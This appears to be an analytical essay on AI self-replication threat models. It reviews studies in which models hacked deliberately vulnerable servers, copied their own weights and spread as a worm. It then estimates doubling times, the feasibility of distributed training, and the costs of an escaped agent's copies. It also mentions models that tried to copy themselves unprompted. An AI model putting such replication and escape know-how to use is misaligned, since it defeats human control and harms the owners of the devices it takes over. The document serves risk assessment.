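A model's weights are a file of numbers, and running them requires inference software, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. A version built for an Nvidia graphics card won't work on the phone-like processor in a television box. Whoever installs the software has to choose the right program, find matching versions of everything it depends on and deal with any errors. An ordinary computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) has only the installation steps that its author wrote in advance. Zhou and Freeman stress that a language model, by contrast, could work out the steps for an unfamiliar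 device.

### Fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman tested the speed of a model on cheap devices separately from the copying. They split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model from Google with about 4 billion active weights, across 15 television boxes. It generated 0.39 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token summary would take 43 minutes.

The boxes probably shared one local network, although 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), a detailed account from a Chinese technology site, mentions only that the researchers networked them. The speed rules out distance as the main cause of the delay. Each token needs 15 messages, so each message would have to take about 170 milliseconds for the network to account for the whole 2.6 seconds. Light in fibre reaches the far side of the Earth in 100 milliseconds.

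The boxes' chips and software must therefore cause most of the delay. Reading the weights accounts for only part of it. If a box reads its memory at 5 gigabytes a second, a twentieth of a desktop computer's speed, then reading the 4 gigabytes of active weights, at one byte per weight, takes 0.8 seconds per token. Slow arithmetic and software overhead probably take up most of the rest.

If the boxes did share a local network, moving them to different cities would lower the speed only from 0.39 to about 0.34 tokens a second, because hops of 25 milliseconds would add 375 milliseconds per token. Latency severely slows a model split across fast graphics cards, but it has little effect on devices this weak.

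A botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android television boxes, according to *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices* (Stanciuc, 2026). At 15 boxes per copy, a botnet of that size could hold about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-weight model. 爱范儿 reports that the study estimated the boxes' combined computing power at roughly that of 40 H100s, or one H100 for every 50,000 boxes.

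Together, the 133,000 copies would write about 52,000 tokens a second, though each would be as slow as before. Putting each copy on fewer boxes would raise the number of copies without adding computing power.

### Installing a model on an unfamiliar device

Zhou and Freeman divide replication into four stages: finding a device, gaining control of it, getting a model running on it and continuing from there. They tested the third stage with Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, on nine types of hardware, from a small Nvidia hobby board to a Mac and a gaming PC. Qwen got a model running on eight of them. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, not a copy of itself, according to the security firm Red Code's summary, *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026).

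Eight out of nine is the success rate by type, not by attempt. In a related test, the first generation succeeded about 45% of the time. Each new instance of the model then inherited its predecessor's code, working environment and short notes on what had failed. After six generations, the success rate rose to between 61% and 84%, according to 爱范儿. Notes like these are only kilobytes in size, so even a very slow link can carry them.

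The researchers let Qwen3.5-9B consult a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but this made no measurable difference. The small model often failed to generate useful questions.

Red Code does not show a complete cycle of installation and further spread on real television boxes. It estimates that installation on them would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for the 26-billion-weight Gemma, based on the boxes' measured speed and the amount of computation the task needs.

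Nearly all of this time goes to the model's reasoning about what to do. At 0.39 tokens a second, Gemma would produce roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in 71 to 150 hours. The H200 in the earlier Llama example runs a larger model at 66 tokens a second and would produce as many in 25 to 53 minutes. Sending Gemma's weights at 20 megabits a second takes less than an hour and a half.

It is less clear how many devices one such estimate covers. A 9-billion-weight model at half a byte per weight needs 4.5 gigabytes, more than a single box has, and Gemma was spread over 15 boxes. If the boxes are identical, the model can work out the steps once and repeat them on the others. If it had to work out the steps from scratch for each of 15 different devices, a single new copy of Gemma would take 44 to 94 days.

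### From one emulated device to the next

The end-to-end test used eight cloud machines behind a firewall, each running software that imitates an Android device. GLM-5.2, which is larger than the other open-weight models tested, was the only one of them to complete the full cycle. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials.

The setup left out two difficulties. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the emulated devices accepted commands without a login, so the researchers call the results an upper bound on real-world success. The devices were also too small to hold GLM-5.2, which ran on a separate server.

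The study therefore found a gap between the models that can run on cheap devices, which have at most about 30 billion weights even when split, and those that can complete the cycle. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that the gap will close by the end of 2026, assuming that small models keep improving at their historical rate. 爱范儿 gives that rate as 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

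A small model that matched GLM-5.2's score would still be limited by the speed of its hardware. It would make fewer mistakes and so might need fewer tokens per installation, but at 0.39 tokens a second, even 20,000 tokens would take 14 hours.

### Copying between servers

Small models have already completed the whole copying process on servers with data-centre chips. Earlier, in 2025, RepliBench tested the steps one at a time. The best model at that time had a better than even chance of succeeding at the hardest versions of only 9 of the 20 task families, but AISI found that models could already set up rented cloud machines and copy weights out of lightly protected systems.

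A year later, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the Palisade Research study mentioned earlier, combined the steps. In each run, an agent on one server had to gain control of a second server, which the researchers had deliberately left vulnerable, and then copy over the weights, the inference software, the agent program and its instructions. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments.

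The open-weight models copied their own weights. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. The largest open-weight model refused in 77 of 124 runs.

| Model | Weights (billion) | Hardware | Gained control of the target | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 | two H100s | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | one A100 | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 | one A100 | 81% | 13% |
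| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 | one A100 | 36% | 0% |

All of these models gained control more often than they produced a working copy. The 122-billion-weight model lost the most attempts when it handed the copying to a second agent, which often failed to find the weight files. Copying and installation were harder for these models than breaking in, at least on targets this easy.

Hosted models cannot copy their own weights, so they installed the 122-billion-weight Qwen instead. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 16% for Opus 4.5 in November and 81% for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached 33%, the same rate as the 27-billion-weight Qwen.

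Air and colleagues also tested whether a new copy could make further copies. Starting from saved images of servers that earlier agents had set up, the largest Qwen succeeded in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented server in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. The three copies took a total of 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human intervention. However, the researchers had set up each server so that the next target was easy to find.

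As expected for full copies, the thousands of kilometres between the servers made little difference. Bandwidth mattered far more. At two bytes per weight, Qwen3.6-27B is 54 gigabytes, which would take 6 hours to copy at 20 megabits a second. Some agents in the wider study noticed that the model was publicly available and, instead of sending the weights, had the new machine download them from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models.

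The 27-billion-weight model's success seems to conflict with Zhou and Freeman's finding that models of this size make too many mistakes to complete the cycle. The hardware probably explains the difference. Setting up a model on a server with a data-centre chip is common and well documented, and the model was already running on a similar machine. Much less help is available for setting one up on an Android device. So a small model may be able to spread between suitable servers well before it can spread between television boxes.

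### A few machines with models and many without

A copy of an agent does not need its own model if a model on another machine can answer its requests. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm that works this way (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). Its open-weight model is small enough to run on a single graphics chip. When the worm gains control of a machine with such a chip, it installs the model there. On weaker machines it installs only the agent program, which sends its requests to a machine that has the model.

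The team released the worm in an isolated network of 33 machines, a mixture of Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices with common security weaknesses. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each. On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chains of copies were seven generations long.

The worm spread from one machine to about 21 in a week, doubling about every 38 hours on average. It may have spread faster at first, since it had fewer new targets left as the week went on.

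Like a hosted-model agent, a copy without its own model is only a small program, and it exchanges only text with the machine that runs the model. Moving the copy therefore avoids a long transfer, and the model runs at the speed of a graphics chip instead of the much slower speed of the television boxes.

The drawback is that most of the copies depend on the machines with graphics chips. Guan and colleagues argue that no single removal would stop the worm, because it can install its model on several machines. But such a population has far fewer independent copies than infected devices, and a device that cannot reach any model can do very little. The number of suitable graphics chips also limits how much the whole population can do.

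### The objections

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, argued that Anthropic's experiments showed no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had designed the setup to succeed. The Dispute Index reports that the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and *The Register*'s Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections. The business professor Ethan Mollick was more sympathetic and took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

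Kurtzer is right that the study did not show self-replication in the strict sense, because Qwen3.5-9B installed a different model and GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a server outside the emulated network. Saxton quotes a line from the study, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The Palisade experiments do meet the strict definition, since the open-weight models copied their own weights and the copies made further copies, but those models needed data-centre chips.

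He is also right that the Anthropic study did not test hacking. This may be its least important omission for cheap devices. Kimwolf took over two million of them without a language model's help, so the difficulty of hacking badly protected devices is not what has held such an agent back. The omission matters much more for well-defended targets, and the other two studies don't fill the gap. Palisade's servers each had one easy weakness and no defences, and Guan and colleagues planted the weaknesses in their network. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

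In all three studies, the researchers gave the models the goal of spreading, so the results measure ability and leave open whether a model would try this unprompted. Air and colleagues cite some separate evidence from a 2025 experiment, in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of servers and their work was under pressure. A model doesn't need any such inclination, though, if a person tells it to spread.

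Anthropic's researchers made the task easier, but every other open-weight model they tried still failed to complete it. The charge that the setup was bound to succeed is therefore the weakest of the criticisms.

Another objection is that large models are hard to copy. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a security expert named Watkins argues that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate because of the resources it needs. Other experts in the article expect that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. This is a good argument about the largest models, but a weaker one about Qwen3.6-27B, which at half a byte per weight would take up only 13.5 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary gaming card.

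### Which step sets the doubling time

If every copy keeps trying to make another, the population multiplies by (1 + success rate) in the time that one attempt takes. This gives

doubling time = time per attempt × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + success rate).

The formula assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and that there is always another suitable machine. The table applies it to the experiments and to a 700-gigabyte model. For the large model, the table uses an assumed installation time of one hour and, as a stand-in, Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%. For the television boxes, it uses the success rates that Qwen3.5-9B achieved on other hardware, with and without inherited notes.

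| Model and machines | Time per attempt | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights, television boxes, no notes | 29–52 hours | 45% | 53–96 hours |
| 9 billion weights, television boxes, with notes | 29–52 hours | 84% | 32–59 hours |
| 27 billion weights, servers with one data-centre chip | 54 minutes | 33% | 2.2 hours |
| 700 gigabytes, servers on 20 megabits/s | 79 hours | 81% | 92 hours |
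| 700 gigabytes, servers on 1 gigabyte/s | 1.2 hours | 81% | 1.4 hours |

For a small model on weak devices, slow inference during installation determines the doubling time. Transfer takes 33 minutes, at most 2% of each attempt, so a faster connection would barely help, while a chip ten times as fast would cut installation to between three and five hours. With Gemma, filling a botnet the size of Kimwolf would take 17 doublings of 71 to 150 hours each, or 50 to 106 days in total, even if every attempt worked, one installation covered all 15 boxes and defenders removed nothing.

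Inherited code could change this estimate considerably. Once one copy has a working set of steps for a common type of device, its descendants could reuse them on every identical device with very little thinking. The time per attempt would then fall towards the half hour the transfer takes, plus the time to find and gain control of the next device. The agent would spread much like an ordinary worm and need the slow installation only for new types of hardware.

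Transfer takes up most of the time needed to copy a large model over a home connection. But a machine that can hold 700 gigabytes of weights is unlikely to be on a home connection, and over a data-centre link the transfer takes 12 minutes. Finding an available machine is harder than transferring the weights. A server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory, so each new copy needs something like eight unused H200s. The doubling times of an hour or two in the table hold only while such servers are available. If each copy needs a week to rent or take over another server, the population doubles about once a week, even with a fast link.

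## Training and self-improvement over slow links

When an agent copies its model, each copy is only as capable as the original. To improve, the agent has to change the model's weights or what surrounds the model, such as its instructions and tools. The most ambitious option is pretraining, which means training a new model from scratch on trillions of tokens. Companies do this in data centres, largely because the chips have to exchange so much data.

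### Why training needs so much traffic

During training, a model predicts each next token of an existing text, and the software uses the errors to work out how to adjust the weights. The result is a gradient, a list with one number for every weight. The usual way to share the work is data parallelism, in which each site holds a whole copy of the model and processes different text. At every step, the sites average their gradients so that all the copies change in the same way.

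In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-weight model over the internet. It has the same number of layers and the same width as Llama-3.1-70B, so if it were split across machines to generate text, each link would carry 16 kilobytes per token. In ordinary training, its gradient takes up 288 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and averaging gradients between sites moves about twice that, or 576 gigabytes, over each site's connection. That is as much data as the activations for 35 million tokens. At 100 megabits a second, the transfer takes nearly 13 hours, whereas 20 servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each can compute the training step in about 40 seconds.

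Each step covers about 8 million tokens, according to *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), so 1.1 trillion tokens need roughly 140,000 steps. Ordinary training would therefore take 200 years on these links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) similarly calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 at 60 megabits a second would take 5,000 years.

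Training a model also takes far more memory than running it. Besides each weight, a chip must store its gradient and several running values, for a total of 16 bytes per weight (Wojdyla, 2026, *Expert parallelism at hero scale*). A 24-gigabyte graphics card could train at most 1.5 billion weights by itself. The 72-billion-weight model needs about 1.2 terabytes, which is most of the memory of a server with eight B200s.

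### Many local steps, then one exchange

Most training over the internet builds on DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Every site starts from the same weights and trains alone on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps. It then works out how far its weights have moved, and the sites average these movements:

average change = sum over sites of (old weights − that site's new weights) ÷ number of sites.

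A second optimiser (the rule that turns a gradient into new weights) treats this average as a gradient and applies it to the old weights. It also adds momentum, so each update moves partly in the direction of earlier ones. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that this produces a much better model than plain averaging. All the sites then start the next round from the same new weights.

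Exchanging once every 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold, and Epoch AI reports only a small loss in performance at that setting. This still isn't enough for the 72-billion-weight model, because the 500 steps take five and a half hours and the chips are then idle for nearly 13 hours during the exchange.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps late. According to Epoch AI, this needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism when each number is rounded to four bits. In the example, rounding shrinks the 576 gigabytes to 72. With 100 local steps per exchange, the sites have 67 minutes to transfer that data, which requires a steady 144 megabits a second in each direction. Most home connections can't upload that fast, but a rented server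 easily can.

Lidin and colleagues compressed the updates further. Each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It added the changes it left out to the next round's, so small changes could build up until they were large enough to send. This cut the size of an update from 288 gigabytes to 2.

The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, which makes training less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

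### Splitting the model during training

DiLoCo requires every site to hold a whole copy of the model, which rules out home computers for all but small models. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, split the layers between machines instead, much as Petals does for running a model. Activations travel forward through the chain, and corrections of the same size travel back. Both would normally overwhelm an internet connection, so the design restricts them to a small set of patterns that take up about a hundredth of the space. Several machines hold each group of layers, and every 20 steps they average 5% of their weights in the background.

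In May and June 2026, the company Pluralis used this system to train an 8.6-billion-weight model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The run used 330 contributors' machines, about 60 at any one time, and processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. When a large group left at once, the model's error rose, then fell back within a few thousand steps.

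The contributors' machines were better than those most households own. The median contributor had 504 gigabytes of RAM and a 703-megabit download connection, and Pluralis required a connection of at least 200 megabits with no more than 80 milliseconds of latency. Pluralis also ran 44 machines of its own, which held the first and last layers and did all the averaging. The run could therefore rely on these machines for essential work, while an agent running on hacked devices would have no such dependable group.

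When a model is split across machines, each machine spends a smaller share of its time waiting as the model grows, because doubling the model's width doubles the traffic between machines but quadruples the computing each one does. Avraham and colleagues therefore expect bandwidth and latency to matter less as models grow. Memory and total computing power remain as big an obstacle as before.

### Failures and mixed chips

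Original DiLoCo makes every site wait for the slowest one. Decoupled DiLoCo (Douillard et al., 2026) removes this requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more text, and sends back the merged result. It can proceed with a single site but waits briefly for others to report. A site that fails misses some rounds and catches up later.

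The team tested this by simulating 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, or one failure about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training, even when it could drop failed chips and continue, did useful work 58% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight sites raised that to 88%, and the two methods produced models that scored almost the same. In another test, four sites used one generation of Google's chips and four used another, with speeds differing by up to 18% before the team added further variation. When all sites had to wait for the slowest, the chips were idle 16% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo eliminated the idle time without lowering the average text score, but removing the grace period reduced the score from 54.4 to 51.4.

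An agent's machines would be far more mismatched than that, since a gaming card can be hundreds of times as fast as a television box. The tests also ran on Google's network and relied on very stable machines for the central program. The results are good evidence that training can survive constant failures, but much weaker evidence that it would work on whatever devices an agent could find.

### The largest runs so far

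Covenant-72B is the largest published run of this type, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026). The table compares it with the Pluralis model and with INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the company Prime Intellect. For the two DiLoCo-style runs, the last column gives the share of time spent computing, but for Pluralis it gives the output relative to a cluster.

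| Run | Weights (billion) | Sites at a time | Tokens (trillion) | Total operations | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 | up to 14, with eight H100s each | 1.0 | 6 × 10²² | 82% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 | 17 on average, with eight B200s each | 1.1 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 | about 60 contributors and 44 company machines | 0.5 | 3.1 × 10²² | 63% |

The 94.5% comes from rounds of 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. Lidin and colleagues say the links did not exceed 500 megabits a second down and 110 up. At those speeds, a 2-gigabyte update would take 145 seconds to upload, and the updates from 19 other sites would take 10 minutes to download. This is hard to reconcile with 70 seconds of communication, though the real links may have been faster. At the stated speeds, the servers would have computed for about 60 to 65% of the time, which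 is still enough to finish the run.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama-2-70B from 2023. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model that the Psyche network trained over the internet, finished a first run of 1.2 trillion tokens but scored only 24.2% on the same test, about what random guessing would achieve.

Leading models use far more compute than Covenant-72B. Rahman cites 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1-405B and an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's GPT-5, which are 80 and 140 times as much. Epoch AI estimated that the largest models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about a thousand times as much compute as internet runs. Even projects well short of the frontier use more compute when they train at a single site. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026)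 describes an open research model with 23 billion active weights and 18 trillion training tokens, trained on donated chips. At the usual six operations per active weight per token, that is 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B.

### How far it could scale

Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that the rates will continue, because the internet projects would run out of computers to add.

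Epoch AI bases its estimate of how far training networks could grow on two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum would pay for a data centre capable of a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch AI concludes that training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but won't catch up with the leading companies this decade.

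The range is wide, and in both precedents people took part willingly, for science or for money. An agent would have to pay people, persuade them, or take over their machines. The trend can be tested as early as March 2027. Twentyfold growth in the year after Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, would mean a training run of about 10²⁵ operations by then.

Rahman instead asks what a determined and well-funded developer could do with many small sites. In the simulation, each site has the computing power of at most 16 H100s, a 100-megabit connection and 100 milliseconds of latency, and training can take up to two years. The simulation calculates useful compute by multiplying raw compute by an efficiency factor, which covers losses from long gaps between exchanges, compression and drift between copies. Drift is usually the largest of these. The simulation also adjusts for the diminishing returns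 of training a small model on ever more text, since small sites can't hold a model large enough for so much data.

| Compute to match | Sites | Efficiency | Hardware cost | Worth after adjusting for model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 60% | $6.3 million | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 101 | 26% | $91 million | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | 15% | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
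| GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2,880 | 42% | $2.3 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |

Latency slows text generation in a split model, but it has almost no effect on training because each exchange takes much longer than the delay. Lower bandwidth, however, greatly increases the cost of training. Reaching 10²⁵ operations costs $13 million in hardware at 1 gigabit a second, $31 million at 100 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits.

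Rahman concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as current leading ones. The last column supports a weaker claim, since $2.3 billion of hardware trains a model equivalent to one using less than a third of GPT-5's compute. Rahman considers the adjustment too harsh because developers often train small models for longer to make them cheap to run. That objection is reasonable for modest overtraining, but this configuration uses 31 times the ideal amount of text for its size.

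The two-year limit is also generous, because it assumes a treaty that has slowed AI progress everywhere. At current rates of progress, Rahman's formula gives a limit of four and a half months, and a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Doing the same work in that time would take more than five times as many machines, and the extra copies would lower the efficiency further. The formulas come from experiments with at most 16 copies of models no larger than 16 billion weights, so the figures for hundreds of sites are rough. The figures for smaller configurations are much more believable, because Covenant-72B came fairly close to them in practice.

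### Fine-tuning

An agent that already has a capable model doesn't need to repeat its pretraining. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller amount of chosen text, for instance to teach the model a skill or a style of behaviour. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chat model by fine-tuning it on 14.8 billion tokens, 1.3% of what pretraining had used. They did this separately from the pretraining run over the internet. At about 9,800 tokens a second, the speed of one server in that run, the fine-tuning would take a single server 17 days and the pretraining three and a half years.

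Fine-tuning can require even less data transfer if it leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. An adapter with 200 million numbers, 0.3% of the model's size, takes up 400 megabytes at two bytes per number. A home connection can download that in 32 seconds, so an agent could train the adapter once and send it to all its copies. Borzunov and colleagues also built fine-tuning into Petals, so someone with one consumer graphics card can adapt a large model whose layers are on other people's computers.

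Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well, suits scattered machines better than pretraining does. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which full copies of the model can do independently, sending back only text. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to improve a 32-billion-parameter model, and generating the attempts took four times as much compute as training on them.

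The copies periodically need the updated weights. At two bytes per weight, these total 64 gigabytes, which take 85 minutes to transfer over the home connection. Epoch AI notes that the attempts can come from a version of the model two to five updates old, which gives slower machines some leeway. The method also needs tasks that software can score. Prime Intellect ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a single cluster.

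### Better notes, or a better model from someone else

An agent can improve without changing any weights. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, inherited code and notes made a small model much better at installation. An agent could also improve its prompts and write new tools. But the model's ability to use this help limits the gains. If a small model can't tell which question to ask a stronger one, longer instructions will not fix that.

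For a larger improvement, the agent can wait for somebody else to release a better open-weight model. Muse Spark Open is 408 gigabytes at half a byte per weight and takes about an hour to download at 1 gigabit a second, and its developer has already paid for the training. However, a new model may not share the old one's goals or may refuse the agent's instructions. The agent might then have to fine-tune it, which takes several data-centre servers for a model of this size.

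The table gives rough costs for the 72-billion-weight example. They are based on an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per B200 and include only the servers whose updates the run used.

| Improvement | Computing needed | Data for each machine | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, prompts and tools | ordinary use of the model | kilobytes | almost nothing extra |
| Another developer's model of the same size | none | 72 gigabytes once, at one byte per weight | almost nothing extra |
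| Fine-tuning like Covenant-72B's | one server for 17 days | 400 megabytes if it trains an adapter | $13,000 |
| Pretraining like Covenant-72B's | 17 servers for 80 days | about 32 gigabytes every 20 minutes | $1 million |

An agent with a modest income could afford everything except the last row, and one with a million dollars could afford that too. But the resulting model would be about as good as one from 2023, and the agent could download a far better one for free. Training a rival to the leading models would take chips worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which puts it out of reach of any agent that has to hide or support itself.

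Hacked household devices don't change this. The two million devices in the Kimwolf botnet have the combined computing power of about 40 H100s. At 30% of peak, the share Epoch AI assumes for data centres, they would need more than a year to do the computation used to train Covenant-72B. In practice they would fall far short of 30%, because a device with 4 gigabytes of memory can hold the values needed to train at most 250 million weights, so a single copy of the model would have to be split across nearly 300 devices.

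These calculations assume today's training methods. Pretraining has become about three times as efficient each year, by the estimate Rahman uses, and a capable agent might find further improvements itself. If it found a method that needed a tenth of the compute, a million-dollar run would achieve as much as 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations do with today's methods. That is more than DeepSeek-V3's training used but less than a tenth of GPT-5's. However, finding such a method would take many experiments, which also need chips. An agent working inside a leading laboratory would have many more chips, with fast connections between them.

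## What it costs to keep scattered copies running

An escaped agent can leave training to others, but it has to pay for every token it writes or else use a machine whose owner pays. Getting a task done costs

cost per completed task = tokens per attempt × cost per token ÷ success rate.

The cost per token is the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the number of tokens it generates in an hour. If an agent succeeds one time in four, each completed task costs as much as four attempts on average.

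### Why data-centre tokens are cheap

AI chips are expensive to buy and fairly cheap to run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. An idle chip therefore costs its owner almost as much as a busy one, even if the whole operating cost is electricity (about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour at full power). Data centres keep their chips busy by batching, or processing many requests in the same step.

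At half a byte per weight, Muse Spark Open fits on one server with eight H100s. In mid-October 2026, customers paid $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At the lower price, renting the server costs about $22 an hour, or about $526 a day.

Suppose each task has 20,000 tokens of context and the KV cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, so each task needs 2 gigabytes of cache. Suppose also that software and communication between chips add 15 milliseconds to every step, and that the model uses 8 of 256 experts per layer for each token.

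| Tasks at once | Data read per step (gigabytes) | Tokens per second per task | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 63 | 63 | $97 |
| 10 | 137 | 50 | 500 | $12 |
| 100 | 591 | 27 | 2,700 | $2.26 |

Batching helps a mixture-of-experts model less than it helps a plain one, because different tasks need different experts. With 100 tasks, the chips have to read nearly all the weights at every step instead of a twentieth. Batching still gives a 43-fold saving. Reading a prompt is even cheaper, at about 11 cents per million tokens if the chips reach 30% of their peak speed. The costs below therefore count only the tokens the agent writes.

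An agent can fill a batch without outside customers by renting a whole server and running 100 of its own tasks on it, at $5.26 a day per task. It loses the saving from batching if it has only one long job, whose steps depend on each other, or if its machines have no memory left for more caches.

Mixed hardware can also waste most of the gain from running many tasks together. Suppose 21 gaming cards in one room split the model's layers between them, and each reads its memory at 1,000 gigabytes a second. One task gets about 26 tokens a second, and 30 tasks together get about 500. If an ordinary desktop computer that reads at 100 gigabytes a second replaces one card, the single task slows only to 21 tokens a second, but the total for all 30 falls to about 85, because every task has to wait its turn at the slow machine. Giving that machine fewer layers would recover some of the loss, if the other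 cards had room for the rest.

### Renting, buying or using other people's machines

GPU rents have been rising. The H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to early September, according to a Korean news report, 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The newer B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in about three months, according to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 in late November. At that price, the pretraining run that cost $1 million at an assumed $4 an hour would cost $2.4 million, and the fine-tuning would cost $31,000 instead of $13,000.

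The rise may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers in recent weeks. 中财网, however, considers the latest dip a small, one-off effect of regulation and the market broadly stable.

Gaming and workstation cards are much cheaper. On 3 December 2026, the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed an RTX 3090, an old gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, at $0.17 an hour. It listed a machine with eight RTX 4090s at $3.74 an hour, but that machine's 384 gigabytes of graphics memory is just short of the 408 that Muse Spark Open needs. Five 96-gigabyte workstation cards would be enough, and would cost about $7 an hour in total at the typical prices in overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. Some listings are cheaper still, but an agent could hardly build a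 large population of copies on them. The lowest offer per gigabyte, an AMD chip with 192 gigabytes for $0.50 an hour, was 79% below its recent median.

The hardware for one copy would cost $30,000, assuming $1,000 for each of 21 second-hand 24-gigabyte cards and $3,000 for each of the three computers that hold them. Over three years, that is $27 a day. Electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $7 a day for a single task, which leaves most of the cards idle, and about $34 a day when 30 tasks keep them all busy.

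Buying machines makes sense only if the agent keeps them long enough to recover their price. At current rents, a cloud company recovers the price of its chips in about nine months, 中财网 reports. Buying a $1,000 gaming card instead of renting one at $0.17 an hour saves enough to cover the card's price in about a year, after electricity. An agent that expected to lose its machines within a few months would do better to rent. An agent that bought them would also need somebody to receive the cards, assemble the computers and replace broken parts.

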